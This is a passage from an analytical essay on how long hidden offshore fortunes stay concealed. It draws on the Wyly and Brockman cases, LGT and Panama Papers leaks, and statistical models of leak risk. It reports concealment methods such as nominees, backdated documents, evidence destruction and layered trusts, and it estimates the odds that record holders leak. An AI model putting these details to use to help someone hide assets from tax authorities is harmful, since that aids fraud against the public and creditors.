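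The brothers started with a single trust company and had added many more by 2004, according to *Sec. v. Wyly*. The SEC alleged that one deal could involve several trustees, each of whom received only the finished papers for its own part, while the Wylys knew the whole plan beforehand. This made it harder for any one trustee to expose the scheme. In a later tax case, Judge Barbara Houser counted 38 offshore companies and ten American ones whose names matched those of the trusts. The Texas Lawbook reports that she saw no reason for such an arrangement except to make the money too hard for the authorities to trace.

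### From the first inquiry to the tax judgment

The SEC sued after investigating for six years, so its inquiry began in about 2004, some 12 years after the first trust was set up. It is uncertain what prompted the inquiry. A bank, broker or trustee may have reported the Wylys, or officials may have noticed odd trading in the companies' shares. The case is therefore better evidence of how investigators prove hidden control than of how they come to suspect it.

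The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations made the matter public on 1 August 2006, when it published *Tax Haven Abuses* (2006). Within a week, OffshoreAlert (2006), a news service on offshore finance, had covered the report's allegations about the Wyly family. The subcommittee had investigated for a year and issued more than 70 subpoenas, according to the *Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2006).

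Four years later, the SEC (2010) accused the brothers of making more than $550 million in undisclosed gains. It also sued their lawyer and their stockbroker. Charles died in 2011, and in 2014 a jury in New York found that the brothers had committed securities fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2015) ordered Sam to give up about $124 million and pay $74 million in interest. He had already filed for bankruptcy and asked the bankruptcy court in Dallas to decide how much tax he owed.

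Sam told that court that he had relied on lawyers and accountants and knew little about how the trusts worked. His lawyers called the arrangement "aggressive but not illegal". Houser replied that accepting this defense would let very rich people hire middlemen to have "plausible deniability" when a fraud came out (quoted in Accounting Today, *Judge Rejects Ex-Billionaire Wyly's Claim of Tax Ignorance*). In May 2016 she found that both brothers had committed tax fraud, though Charles's widow had known nothing about it (Fortune, 2016).

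She then ordered Sam to pay $1.11 billion. The American Bankruptcy Institute breaks this down into about $135 million in tax, $402 million in interest and $570 million in penalties. The interest was three times the tax because the concealment had lasted for years, and some of the debt went back to the early 1990s.

### Brockman's private trust company

Brockman denied the criminal charges against him, and they never went to trial. The fullest account of what he allegedly did is the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Robert T. Brockman* (2020), which quotes many of his emails but gives only the prosecutors' version.

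The trust at the centre of the case dated from 1981 and had four beneficiaries: Brockman, his wife, his brother and his sister-in-law. In 1995 he created the St John's Trust Company in Bermuda to act as trustee and chose its directors. The trust held companies in Nevis and the British Virgin Islands. One company in the network, Point Investments, invested in funds run by Vista Equity Partners, a California investment firm. Prosecutors say that Brockman made about $2 billion this way from 1999 onwards, had it paid into accounts in Bermuda and Switzerland, and reported none of it to the IRS.

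Brockman ran the network through his own encrypted email system. His code name was "Permit", two of his helpers were "Redfish" and "Bonefish", and the IRS was "the house". He had Redfish buy a program called Evidence Eliminator. He also explained that printer paper carries a code showing the month it was made, and that he set aside packets of dated paper in case he needed to backdate documents. He kept undated resignation letters from all his nominees.

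Brockman also learned from the publicity about the Wylys what investigators were looking for. On 27 August 2006, less than four weeks after the Senate report came out, he told two of his helpers that he had read it. He then had the A. Eugene Brockman Children's Trust renamed the A. Eugene Brockman Charitable Trust.

The precautions worked against at least one large bank. Brockman's software company had borrowed $2.4 billion through Deutsche Bank, on terms that barred him from buying the debt through companies he controlled. In early 2009 Redfish told the bank that he represented a Swiss client, and he bought more than $67 million of the debt for a company called Edge. He sent the bank at least three emails about who owned and controlled the buyers, and none mentioned Brockman. That March the bank, unaware that Brockman had already started buying the debt, sent him a presentation on lawful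 ways to do so.

### Evatt Tamine and the search in Bermuda

Redfish appears in the indictment only as "Individual One", but the details match Evatt Tamine, an Australian lawyer in Bermuda. Bermuda's Royal Gazette reports that Brockman hired Tamine in January 2004 to work on his offshore trusts. By 2011 Individual One was earning $420,000 a year plus bonuses, and Brockman gave him written performance reviews.

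Brockman wanted to approve even small costs, such as any expense over $2,000 on a house in Colorado. From 2011 he had Individual One report every transfer of $100,000 or more. Brockman needed such reports to know what his nominees were doing with over a billion dollars, but the reports he had a nominee write are also evidence that he was in charge.

Prosecutors say that in June 2016 Brockman expected a grand jury investigation and learned that the widow of an earlier nominee had papers and devices that could reveal his control. The nominee's death had left this evidence with someone Brockman had not chosen. Over the next four months, Individual One allegedly made several trips to the United States to destroy evidence with shredders and hammers.

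On 5 September 2018, IRS agents and Bermudian police searched Tamine's home office. According to *United States of America vs. Robert T. Brockman* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2022), the search produced significant evidence of a tax evasion scheme going back decades. Police also searched his storage unit. Tamine signed an immunity agreement that year and later testified three times before the grand jury that indicted Brockman.

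Prosecutors had a second insider, Robert Smith, the head of Vista. Lynch (2020) reported for Reuters that Smith turned against Brockman to avoid prosecution himself. It is not clear which of the two insiders mattered more to the case, or who first led investigators to Brockman.

Brockman had tried to keep Individual One loyal. In 2014 the nominee asked for a house in Australia where his family could live if he were "subjected to proceedings", and Brockman agreed to provide $3 million. The money would have provided for his family, but only the authorities could offer him immunity. The better a nominee understands the scheme, the more useful his evidence is to them and the more he has to fear if he stays silent.

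Although Tamine cooperated, he told an American court that Brockman had broken no laws in the United States, according to The Royal Gazette's *Lawyer testifies his billionaire boss did nothing illegal*. He may have been protecting himself, since he was under investigation in Bermuda and Switzerland. But he could also have described how the trust operated and still sincerely disagreed with prosecutors about whether its income was taxable, which no jury ever decided.

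Brockman's lawyers said he had dementia and could not stand trial. In May 2022 a judge ruled that he was exaggerating his symptoms and was competent, but he died that August. The IRS pursued his estate, which agreed in December 2025 to pay $750 million. Bloomberg Government's *Estate of Billionaire Brockman to Pay $750 Million in Tax Case* (2025) puts the back taxes at $456 million. Townsend (2025), in *Brockman Civil Case with Civil Fraud Penalties Settled*, says the rest was civil fraud penalties and estimates that interest would bring the total to more than $1.5 billion.

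The IRS had asked for $993 million before interest, according to The Wealth Advisor, so both sides compromised. The settlement doesn't prove Brockman guilty of the crimes in the indictment, but an estate with a strong defence probably wouldn't have accepted fraud penalties of nearly $300 million.

### What the precautions bought

The table gives the main dates in each case. "First proof" is the earliest date when investigators are known to have had substantial evidence of who was in control.

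| | Wylys | Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | March 1992 | 1999, using a trust set up in 1981 |
| First official suspicion | about 2004 | by September 2018, possibly by mid-2016 |
| First proof | by August 2006 | September 2018 |
| Public charge | July 2010, civil | October 2020, criminal |
| Outcome | fraud verdict in 2014, tax judgment in 2016 | no criminal trial, tax settlement in 2025 |

The Wylys' control stayed hidden for 12 to 14 years, and Brockman's for 17 to 19 if the allegations are true. Two cases can't establish a rate, because nobody knows how many similar fortunes investigators have missed. These two also involved enough money to justify years of work on a single family, and the owners lived where American courts could reach them.

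A private trustee removes some of the risks that ended other owners' secrecy. The St John's Trust Company had no notorious clients to attract reporters, and a thief looking for names to sell to tax offices would have found only one family there. Brockman still needed banks, and their files could have leaked. But his nominees dealt with the banks, so a stolen bank file might have led to Tamine but not to Brockman.

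Brockman's method left one administrator, Tamine, knowing nearly everything. Encryption could stop outsiders from reading Brockman's emails, but Tamine had to be able to read them. When agents arrived at Tamine's house, they did not need to go through thousands of clients' records, as reporters did with the Panama Papers, or fight a bank for names, as the IRS did with UBS. The Wylys divided the work among more people, which left the authorities with more firms to question. Both methods still required helpers who knew enough to carry out the owner's wishes.

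It is harder to say whether discipline made the secrets last. Both fortunes stayed hidden for more than a decade, but they might have stayed hidden as long with an ordinary provider whose files never leaked. Brockman's methods may have hurt him once investigators arrived, because instructions to backdate papers and destroy evidence are hard to explain as ordinary trust business.

A trusted helper can also steal. OffshoreAlert's *Tangarra Consultants* reports that a Bermuda court ordered Tamine to repay about $28 million that he had allegedly misappropriated from the Brockman trust. An owner who claims to have no control over a trust will find it hard to stop its administrator from stealing. He can't easily sue without explaining why he thinks the money is his, and a dismissed administrator can tell the tax authorities what he knows.

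## How long the exposed owners had stayed hidden

James Marsh, the Florida contractor with money at LGT, set up his first two foundations there in 1985. The money stayed hidden for 17 years if concealment ended when Heinrich Kieber copied the bank's files, which he had done by the end of 2002. It stayed hidden for 22 years if the end was the start of the IRS investigation in 2007, or 23 if it was the Senate report that published Marsh's name in July 2008. Marsh died in June 2006, and LGT had not told its clients about the theft, so he probably never knew that a copy of his file existed.

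### The four dates

A full history of a hidden asset needs four dates: the start of the hidden ownership, the copying of the records, official exposure and public exposure. Marsh was first exposed in the IRS inquiry, so his concealment lasted 22 years. Copying the records doesn't end the concealment, because the owner can go on avoiding tax while a thief has the file. The copying date shows how long the record holder kept the file safe, which was about 17 years in Marsh's case.

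The date when concealment began is the hardest to establish. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gives conflicting dates for the other two foundations Marsh owned. The summary of its report dates them to 1998 and 2004, while the detailed account, citing a letter from the family's lawyers, dates both to the 1980s. The later dates match the statutes the family handed over, but those statutes may have replaced older ones.

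A provider's file also begins when the client arrives, and by then he may have been hiding money elsewhere for years. LGT set up a foundation for Harvey Greenfield, a New York businessman in the toy trade, in 1992. In March 2001 he and his son spent five hours at the bank discussing about $30 million that they held through a Bank of Bermuda office in Hong Kong. LGT's file could not show when the Greenfields first went offshore. Michael Miskin, a British client, brought millions of Swiss francs to LGT in the early 1990s, apparently from another Liechtenstein bank after his wife's lawyers had learned of his account there. The LGT account began a second period of concealment after the first had failed. Richard Chong's family foundation had belonged to his father, so the family's concealment began before his own.

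Copying is easier to date because a document's date is the earliest it could have been copied. The LGT papers on William Wu include a bank memorandum dated 26 June 2002, so Kieber must have taken at least that part of the archive on or after that day.

### Ten owners

The LGT dates in the table come from the Subcommittee's report. "No leak" means that, as far as anyone knows, investigators found the owner without using a stolen archive.

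| Owner | Start | Records copied | Official exposure | Public exposure | Concealment duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Marsh, LGT | 1985 | by late 2002 | 2007 | July 2008 | 22 years |
| Gonzalez family, LGT | 1986 | by late 2002 | by July 2008 | July 2008 | about 22 years |
| Harvey Greenfield, LGT | 1992 | by late 2002 | by July 2008 | July 2008 | about 16 years |
| Michael Miskin, LGT | early 1990s | by late 2002 | by July 2008 | July 2008 | 15 to 18 years |
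| William Wu, LGT | 1996 | by late 2002 | by July 2008 | July 2008 | about 12 years |
| Veronica Wu, LGT | 1997 | by late 2002 | by July 2008 | July 2008 | about 11 years |
| Frank Lowy, LGT | by 1997 | by late 2002 | by July 2008 | July 2008 | at least 11 years |
| Sergei Roldugin, Sonnette Overseas | 2007 | 2015 | April 2016 | April 2016 | about 9 years |
| Sam and Charles Wyly | 1992 | no leak | 2004 to 2006 | August 2006 | 12 to 14 years |
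| Robert Brockman | 1999 | no leak | 2016 to 2018 | October 2020 | 17 to 19 years |

Some of these entries are less certain than they look. An owner could have declared his LGT account to the tax authorities, who would then have known about it all along. Lowy's entry relies on the bank's notes, which also mention structures it had run for his family "for years" before the 1997 foundation. Brockman's relies on an indictment that never reached trial. Roldugin's entry gives nine years for him as the owner on paper, but he may have been a nominee.

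The Marsh inquiry also shows that the IRS had at least some of the LGT data in 2007, months before it announced action against more than 100 taxpayers. The agency may have known of other Americans in the table by then, which would shorten their durations by up to about a year.

On these dates, five of the ten secrets lasted 14 years or less and five lasted 15 years or more. Kieber's theft ended seven of them, so the differences among those seven reflect only when each client joined LGT. The Gonzalez family, who sold Volvos in Puerto Rico, stayed hidden twice as long as Veronica Wu, William's sister, because they joined the bank 11 years earlier. The other three secrets ended with the Mossack Fonseca leak and the two American investigations, so all ten durations depend on only four events.

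How the LGT clients used their money made little difference to when they were exposed. Marsh's lawyers told the IRS that he had apparently spent none of his foundations' money in more than 20 years. William Wu withdrew about $2.6 million from his between 2001 and 2003, including a $100,000 bank cheque drawn through HSBC so that it would be hard to trace to LGT. Both men's names came out of the same archive. An inspector might have caught Wu earlier by studying his spending, but none is known to have done so.

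### How long the companies lasted

Ten owners are too few to give a typical duration. The Mossack Fonseca files allow a much larger count, though of companies rather than hidden owners. *Explore the Panama Papers Key Figures*, by Carvajal, Cabra and colleagues for ICIJ, analysed when more than 210,000 companies opened and closed. Less than 1 per cent of them dated from before 1977.

Mossack Fonseca's internal database had no closing date for companies, because owners rarely close an offshore company formally. Instead, either the firm marked the company inactive, or the owner stopped paying the fees and the company was struck off the register. Carvajal and colleagues counted a company as active until the earlier of these two dates. This probably makes some lifetimes too long, since an owner may stop using a company well before either date.

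Counting only formal dissolutions would give far longer lifetimes. ICIJ's *Seven years after the Panama Papers, the country sees a dramatic decrease* cites a Bloomberg Línea analysis of Panama's public registry that found seven dissolutions of companies and private-interest funds in 2013 and 5,575 in 2022. An estimate based on the 2013 figure would have implied that Panamanian companies almost never end.

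ICIJ's *The growth*, a chart drawn from the same files, shows the number of active companies peaking at almost 82,000 in 2009. ICIJ says there that offshore companies are normally active only for a short time, but doesn't give an average. The published figures set an upper limit on it. If 82,000 companies had been active in each of the 39 years from 1977 to 2015, they would have accumulated about 3.2 million years of active life, or just under 15 years for each of the 214,488 entities in the files. The true average must be well below this, because the firm started with few companies and took decades to reach its peak.

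The average lifetime can also be estimated roughly from the number of companies opened each year. *Expropriations, Property Confiscations and New Offshore Entities* (Bayer, Hodler and colleagues, 2018) found that incorporations were highest from 2005 to 2007, at around 12,000 a year. In a business of constant size, the number of active companies equals the number opened each year multiplied by their average lifetime, so 82,000 active companies would imply an average of about seven years (82,000 ÷ 12,000). This is probably a little low, because Mossack Fonseca was still growing until 2009 and many of the companies then active dated from years with fewer incorporations. An average of seven to ten years would fit both this calculation and the first.

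The total fell after 2009. ICIJ's *40 years of offshore companies opening and closing* reports that clients rapidly deactivated companies from that year on. That same year, the G20 governments pressed tax havens into signing more than 300 treaties on exchanging bank information, which might have persuaded some owners to close their companies. But Lehne and Zhuang found that only a small fraction of the entities in ICIJ's database linked a country and a haven that had signed a treaty with each other.

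The financial crisis may have mattered more. Haberly and Gullo (2026), in *What drives offshore shell company formation*, studied companies that clients in developing and post-communist countries had formed with Mossack Fonseca and Appleby. The number formed each year closely tracked American share prices and British property prices. If people mainly formed companies to hold investments, they would have had less use for them after a crash. But Haberly and Gullo studied only formation, so their results can't establish why companies closed.

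Nobody seems to have published a study of how long the companies in ICIJ's database lasted, although the database includes the dates. Dominguez, Pantoja and colleagues (2020), in *Panama Papers' offshoring network behavior*, list separate fields for incorporation, inactivation, striking off and dormancy, but they used the data to map links between countries and did not analyse time. Start dates are nearly complete for the Panama Papers, where Bayer and colleagues dropped only 816 entities because they lacked one.

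Most researchers have asked why people form offshore companies. Bayer and colleagues found that when the press in a country began reporting confiscations of property, the chance that someone there would form at least one offshore company that month rose by about three percentage points. The effect came from countries with clean and effective governments. They took this to suggest that criminals were moving assets out of reach.

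The evidence on political change is mixed. Lehne and Zhuang found that the number of new offshore companies linked to a country almost doubled about four months before its leader changed. Haberly and Gullo found that regime change reduced the number linked to highly corrupt and post-communist countries. They concluded that elites there move wealth offshore steadily while in power rather than rushing to do so when threatened. The two studies cover different countries, and change of leader is a much broader category than change of regime. But if Haberly and Gullo are right, a politician's hidden wealth may have no single starting date, and the company a reporter finds could have been incorporated years after the concealment began.

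### When the company closes and the secret continues

Owners could stay hidden long after their companies closed. Mossack Fonseca never had more than about 82,000 active companies, so at least 132,000 of its 214,488, or 62 per cent, had closed before the leak. The firm kept the files of closed companies, and the owners' names stayed secret until those files came out. If someone had opened a company in 1990 and let it lapse in 1995, their ownership would have stayed secret for 26 years, until 2016.

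Veronica Wu's foundation at LGT operated for four years. She closed it in 2001 and moved the money to another foundation, in Hong Kong, with accounts at Credit Suisse in Zurich. The Subcommittee could not tell whether she controlled the second foundation. Her link to the first stayed hidden for about seven years after it closed. If she controlled the second, she was still hiding money when her name came out.

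William Wu used one structure after another. In June 2002 LGT staff told him that American law required him to report his foundation, and that it needed restructuring. Over the next four years the foundation acquired a company in the British Virgin Islands and transferred nearly $1.2 million to it as an interest-free loan with no repayment date. The foundation then passed its main remaining assets to a new foundation, Desert Rose, and dissolved. A researcher with only the incorporation records would see one foundation that lasted about ten years and another that had just begun, although Wu had been hiding assets continuously for 12 years.

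Changing the structure did not protect Wu. The stolen files ended in 2002, too early to cover Desert Rose, but they identified him, and he disclosed the later accounts to the Subcommittee himself. The Marsh family's lawyers likewise went beyond the two foundations that LGT administered. In May 2008 they gave the IRS details of all four of the family's foundations, which had accounts at five Liechtenstein banks.

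It is unclear how many owners replaced old companies as Wu did. GI ACE, a research programme on corruption, published preliminary results from the project that Haberly and Gullo later reported on. Major changes in a country's legal and property rules led people there to form more offshore companies, but the researchers did not see more existing ones dissolve at the same time. That suggests that, at least on those occasions, owners were adding companies without giving up the old ones. The database does not reliably show when two companies belong to the same person, so nobody can yet combine the lifetimes of one owner's companies to measure how long that owner stayed hidden.

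A company can also be older than the concealment, if the owner buys it ready-made. Brockman's main trust dated from 1981, but prosecutors accused him of hiding income only from 1999 onward. For a single owner, the lifetime shown in the register may therefore be much shorter or much longer than the period of concealment.

### From copying to exposure

Years can pass between the copying of a file and its first use. The table compares six leaks with a reported copying date, exact or approximate.

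| Leak | Records copied | Officials had names | Names published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGT | by late 2002 | 2006 | from February 2008, for a few clients |
| HSBC | about 2007 | by January 2009 | October 2012 for Greek clients, February 2015 for selected others |
| Offshore Leaks | by 2011 | no earlier use known | 2013 |
| Panama Papers | 2015 | April 2016 | April 2016 |
| Appleby | November 2015 to May 2016, by the firm's account | no earlier use known | November 2017 |
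| Cayman National | 2016 | no earlier use known | November 2019 |

The longest delays came when a thief or a government had a reason to keep the files private. Kieber sold the LGT data about four years after the theft, and Germany then prepared its cases in secret for two more years. French officials got the HSBC names quickly, but the public learned them much later because tax offices in several countries preferred to settle privately with the clients.

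Files that went straight to reporters came out sooner, usually within one to two years of being copied. Journalists spent most of that time reading and checking documents and coordinating between newsrooms. The Cayman National files took longer, but in that case the hacker had the files and could decide when to release them.

Most owners in a large leak stay hidden after the first news stories, because reporters write about only a few of them. According to *The political economy of big data leaks* (2022), ICIJ released the searchable Panama Papers data on 9 May 2016, five weeks after the first articles, and only then could the public look up the owners reporters had not written about. The gap was longer for the Pandora Papers, which came out in 2021, because ICIJ did not add the data from Trident Trust, Asiaciti and several other providers to the database until May 2022. ICIJ has published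 data from only seven of the 19 government registries in the Paradise Papers, so people who appear only in the other 12 may still be unknown to the public.

Officials could read the Panama Papers articles and search the index before they had any of the documents. Germany's federal police did not buy the documents until 2017. An owner named in the index could therefore be publicly exposed for a year or more before an investigator saw the power of attorney or bank form that proved the case against him.

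During a long delay between theft and exposure, owners kept paying for protection that could no longer work. In 2005, about three years after Kieber copied the archive, new statutes for Marsh's foundations forbade drawing the attention of outsiders, "especially foreign authorities", to the foundations' affairs. William Wu's restructuring also took place entirely after the theft.

The delay could also harm people who were looking for the assets. In 2003 a British court ordered Miskin to pay his former wife £3 million and transfer a California property to her. She eventually got the property through an American court but could not collect the money. Neither court knew about Miskin's foundation, which had held about $6 million at LGT at the end of 2001. A copy of LGT's file on him had already left the bank by the time of the British order.

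## What leaked files cannot show about secrets that held

All ten owners with dated histories were exposed after 9 to 22 years. The table leaves out owners who are still hidden, and nobody knows how many there are. The durations may therefore reflect how leaks happen more than how long a typical secret lasts.

### Counting only the secrets that broke

Leaked files from two countries could look the same even if hiding fails far more often in one than in the other. Suppose that in each country 100 hidden owners come to light after an average of 12 years. If another 100 are never found in the first country and 9,900 are never found in the second, hiding fails half the time in the first and one time in a hundred in the second.

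Owners who do not appear in leaks probably differ from those who do. Villamil, Kertész and Wachs (2022), in *Computational Approaches to the Study of Corruption*, think more effective corruption rings probably go undetected for longer. If the same is true of hidden owners, the methods in leaked files are on average weaker than those that stayed secret.

An owner who is still hidden is useful evidence if researchers know he exists, because his secret has already lasted a certain time. Statisticians call such a case censored. Suppose ten owners went offshore in 2000, and by 2020 four had been exposed, after 5, 8, 12 and 15 years. Those four secrets lasted an average of 10 years. The other six owners have each been hidden for 20 years, so the ten have 160 years of concealment in total and only four exposures, or one for every 40 years. If the risk of exposure is constant, the average secret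 lasts 40 years, four times the average for the exposed owners. Medical researchers routinely make this correction because they know which patients are still alive, but it can't be made for offshore owners because nobody has a list of those still hidden.

Random tax audits have not worked as a way to find offshore accounts that have not leaked. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman explain why in *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017). Domestic banks report their customers' income to the tax office, but auditors get little information from tax havens. Random audits in Denmark found that only 2.2 per cent of people with capital income were evading tax. In the leaked HSBC files, the Danish and Norwegian authorities found that residents had failed to declare 90 to 95 per cent of their accounts. The Danish audits also reached only seven people in the richest 0.01 per cent, the group most likely to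 have money offshore.

### Why a snapshot favours long-lived companies

A file that lists a provider's clients on one day has a different bias, toward long-lived companies. Suppose a provider opens two companies a year, one of which lasts one year and the other nine. The companies it opens last five years on average. On any given day, however, it has one short-lived company and nine long-lived ones on its books, and those ten last 8.2 years on average. The provider opens equal numbers of each, but the long-lived ones stay on its books longer, so a leaked list is more likely to include them.

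The effect is larger if companies close at a constant rate. If the mean lifetime is five years, the companies open on the day of the leak have existed for five years on average. Since their age doesn't affect their chance of closing, they also have five years left on average, so their average lifetime is ten years. In general, the average lifetime of companies in a snapshot equals the mean of the squared lifetimes divided by the mean lifetime. Here, that is 50 ÷ 5 = 10 years.

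Five years is a short life for a real offshore company. The BVI Financial Services Commission's *Q4 2024 Statistical Bulletin* reports 356,675 companies on the British Virgin Islands register at the end of 2024, with 7,229 added that quarter. Chambers and Partners, which publishes guides to law firms, gives 356,256 active companies a year later, so the register was hardly growing. At that quarter's rate, about 29,000 companies are added each year, which implies a mean life of about 12 years. If companies closed at a constant rate, those on the register today would last about 24 years on average from incorporation to closure.

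The bias affects some leaks more than others. Mossack Fonseca kept the files of companies that had closed, so a researcher can follow all the companies it formed in a given year, including those that lasted only a few months. Companies still open when the files leaked are censored cases, because their full lifespans are unknown. HSBC's 2007 client list is closer to a snapshot, and a researcher who averaged how long those clients had been with the bank would give too much weight to those who stayed longest.

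### Which firms leaked

Leaks come from particular firms, and different firms serve different clients. Suppose 1,000 clients of Caribbean agents stay hidden for an average of 8 years and 1,000 clients of European banks for an average of 20, so the average for all 2,000 is 14 years. If leaked files cover 200 of the Caribbean agents' clients and 20 of the European banks', the average in those files is about 9 years.

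ICIJ's database covers offshore owners unevenly. Lehne and Zhuang found a correlation of 0.56 between countries' leaked entities and their offshore wealth, which means wealth accounts for about 31% of the variation. French, German and Italian owners are under-represented, so an estimate of how long concealment lasts based on the database would mainly reflect the firms that Russians and Britons used.

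The HSBC files are more representative. Alstadsæter and colleagues compared each country's share of the money at HSBC's Swiss bank with its share of all foreign money in Switzerland. On average, the HSBC share rose one for one with the Swiss share, and the Swiss shares explained 80 per cent of the variation in the HSBC shares. Venezuela, the United States and Brazil were overrepresented at HSBC, partly because the bank had merged with two others that had many American and Brazilian clients. Venezuela's total included one account, in the name of its national treasurer, that held $11.9 billion.

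A bank's clients can match the industry's by nationality and still be more or less cautious. HSBC advertised in airports around the world, and Alstadsæter and colleagues suggest that its clients may have been less wealthy than those of more discreet banks. A researcher could give French clients more weight to correct for their small number, but weighting cannot show how people who chose a bank that has never leaked behave.

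### A rough hazard rate for record holders

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a secret still intact will break. Here, h is the hazard rate for a leak from a single record holder. If h is 1 per cent, the record holder has about a 99 per cent chance of keeping its files safe for one year and about a 98 per cent chance (0.99 × 0.99) for two. As each year is divided into smaller and smaller steps, the chance of lasting t years approaches the exponential function exp(−ht).

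Most owners depend on more than one firm. If k firms each have a file that names the owner, and a leak at one does not affect the others, the secret survives only if all of them keep it. Multiplying the k separate chances gives:

S(t) = exp(−kht)

S(t) is the chance that no leak has exposed the owner after t years. For the Madrid surgeon, k is three because her banker, provider and bank may all know who she is.

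Estimating h is the hard part. The files of about 25 providers have reached journalists or the public since 2013. The Government of the Virgin Islands (2025) reports that 104 firms were authorised to act as registered agents in the British Virgin Islands, where every company must have one. If that number was steady, those agents had about 1,350 years of combined business over 13 years. If all 25 leaked providers had been among them, h would be about 1.8 per cent a year.

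That figure is too high for the territory, because some of the 25 were Cypriot firms that probably had no licence there. Trident Trust has a licence there, according to its own profile at Chambers and Partners, and Mossack Fonseca registered more companies there than almost anywhere else. If only three of the 25 belong in the count, h falls to about 0.2 per cent.

Swiss banks provide a separate check. Alstadsæter and colleagues say that more than 200 banks operated in Switzerland in 2007, and Stolper counted 11 important data leaks in just over eight years. That gives an annual leak rate of a little under 0.7 per cent per bank. Some of those leaks happened outside Switzerland, which makes the figure too high, but the count would also leave out any bank that paid off its blackmailer.

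The table uses 0.2, 0.7 and 2 per cent for h, and shows the chance that an owner escapes every leak.

| h per year | Record holders (k) | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |
| 0.2% | 3 | 99.4% | 97% | 89% |
| 0.7% | 1 | 99.3% | 97% | 87% |
| 0.7% | 3 | 97.9% | 90% | 66% |
| 2% | 1 | 98.0% | 90% | 67% |
| 2% | 3 | 94.2% | 74% | 30% |

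Over one year the choice of h hardly matters. Over 20 years, an owner known to three firms has a 30 to 89 per cent chance of staying out of a leak, depending on h. Half of such owners would appear in a leak within about 12 years at the highest rate and about 116 years at the lowest. Both results are compatible with the ten known durations, since some secrets are exposed early even when most secrets of that kind last a long time.

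The formula covers only the risk of exposure through leaks. A divorce, a tax audit or a nominee who talks adds a separate risk. The formula also counts every leak as an exposure, although some leaked files do not name the real owner.

The rate per provider may also understate the risk to a typical owner. Trident says it is the agent for a "significant proportion" of active companies in the British Virgin Islands. If one of 104 agents had a tenth of all companies, a leak from that agent would affect less than 1 per cent of agents but 10 per cent of companies.

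### When record holders fail together

Fourteen of the 25 leaked providers appeared in the Pandora Papers, which came from one source, so the 25 were not separate events. Without that source, the count would fall to about 12, because the files of one of the fourteen, Asiaciti, had already leaked. Every estimate based on the count would then roughly halve. Thirteen years with so few separate events is not enough to establish a precise rate.

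Shared risks also change how much an extra record holder adds to the chance of exposure. If the surgeon's three firms store their files with the same contractor, and a break-in there is the only danger, she faces one risk instead of three, because a single break-in would expose all three files. At 2 per cent a year, her chance of staying hidden for 20 years is 67 per cent, compared with 30 per cent under the formula for three independent firms.

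A leak at one firm can also add to an owner's risk by making leaks at other firms more likely, as Germany's payment for the LGT data may have done. A leak rate averaged over calm and busy years will be too high for the calm years and too low for the busy ones.

The number of record holders can also grow. An owner who changes provider every five years leaves a file behind each time. After 20 years, four firms have held his file for 20, 15, 10 and 5 years, a total of 50 years. If h is 0.7 per cent, the chance that none of them has leaked it is about 70 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if he had stayed with the first firm.

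Owners also differ in how much risk they run. If half of them face a 5 per cent chance of exposure each year and half face a 0.1 per cent chance, about 73 per cent of those still hidden after 20 years belong to the safer half. The average risk is therefore lower for a secret that has lasted 20 years than for a new one, even though neither group has become more careful. Assuming that the risk measured in the early years stays the same would overestimate how many old secrets will break.

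### Grimes's model of how long people keep secrets

Counting people instead of firms leads to a very similar formula. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. Grimes, a physicist, assumed that N people know the secret, that each has a chance p per year of giving it away, and that one leak is enough to end it. The chance that the secret has come out after t years is:

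L = 1 − exp(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When few people are involved, φ is almost exactly Np. The secret then survives with probability exp(−Npt), the same formula as for record holders, except that N counts people instead of firms.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | p per person per year |
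|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Using the lowest value, to favour the conspirators, he found that at most 1,257 people could know a secret if its chance of coming out within ten years was to stay at or below 5 per cent. The limit was 628 people for 20 years and 125 for a century. He estimated that a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would be almost certain to be exposed in less than four years.

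Because φ cannot exceed 1, the formula caps expected leaks at one a year, however many people know the secret. Exposure therefore takes at least three years to become 95 per cent likely, even with a million conspirators. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixes a separate mistake by replacing the equation for cases in which the number of conspirators changes. In the original graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. The results for a constant number of conspirators did not change.

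The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used three exposed secrets and no unexposed ones, and that nobody can know how many unexposed ones there are. Using only exposed secrets can greatly inflate the estimated leak rate. Suppose 100 groups of 1,000 people each try to keep a secret for ten years, and three fail after five years. The true rate is three leaks in 985,000 person-years, or about 0.000003 per person per year. Applying Grimes's method to a group that failed gives 0.00015, about 50 times too high.

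Grimes admits that using exposed cases may bias p upwards, but argues that his other choices make up for it. He counted everyone at the NSA, which lowers p because far fewer people can have known about the programme. But there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, since one depends on how many secrets were kept and the other on how many employees knew.

Hagen's criticism of how Grimes applies the model is stronger. If only a few hundred people at NASA would have had to know about a hoax, Grimes's estimate of the number involved is about a thousand times too high. With 400 people and Grimes's lowest value of p, the chance of exposure within 50 years is only about 8 per cent. The result therefore depends almost entirely on who counts as knowing the secret. This is no reason to believe in a hoax, which astronomers in other countries could have exposed without a leak.

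If 100 employees at the surgeon's three firms could connect her to her offshore company, Grimes's lowest value of p gives her a 99 per cent chance of staying hidden for 20 years, and his highest gives her 61 per cent. Birkenfeld's department at UBS suggests a higher rate, with one informant in roughly 600 person-years of work, or about 0.0017 per person per year. That is seven times Grimes's highest value, but the UBS case, like Grimes's cases, is known only because somebody talked.

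Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady's argument that exposure does not always mean failure, because many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their purpose. James Marsh kept his foundations secret until he died, so the concealment worked for him, even though his case now counts as a broken secret.

### Leaked clients matched to tax records

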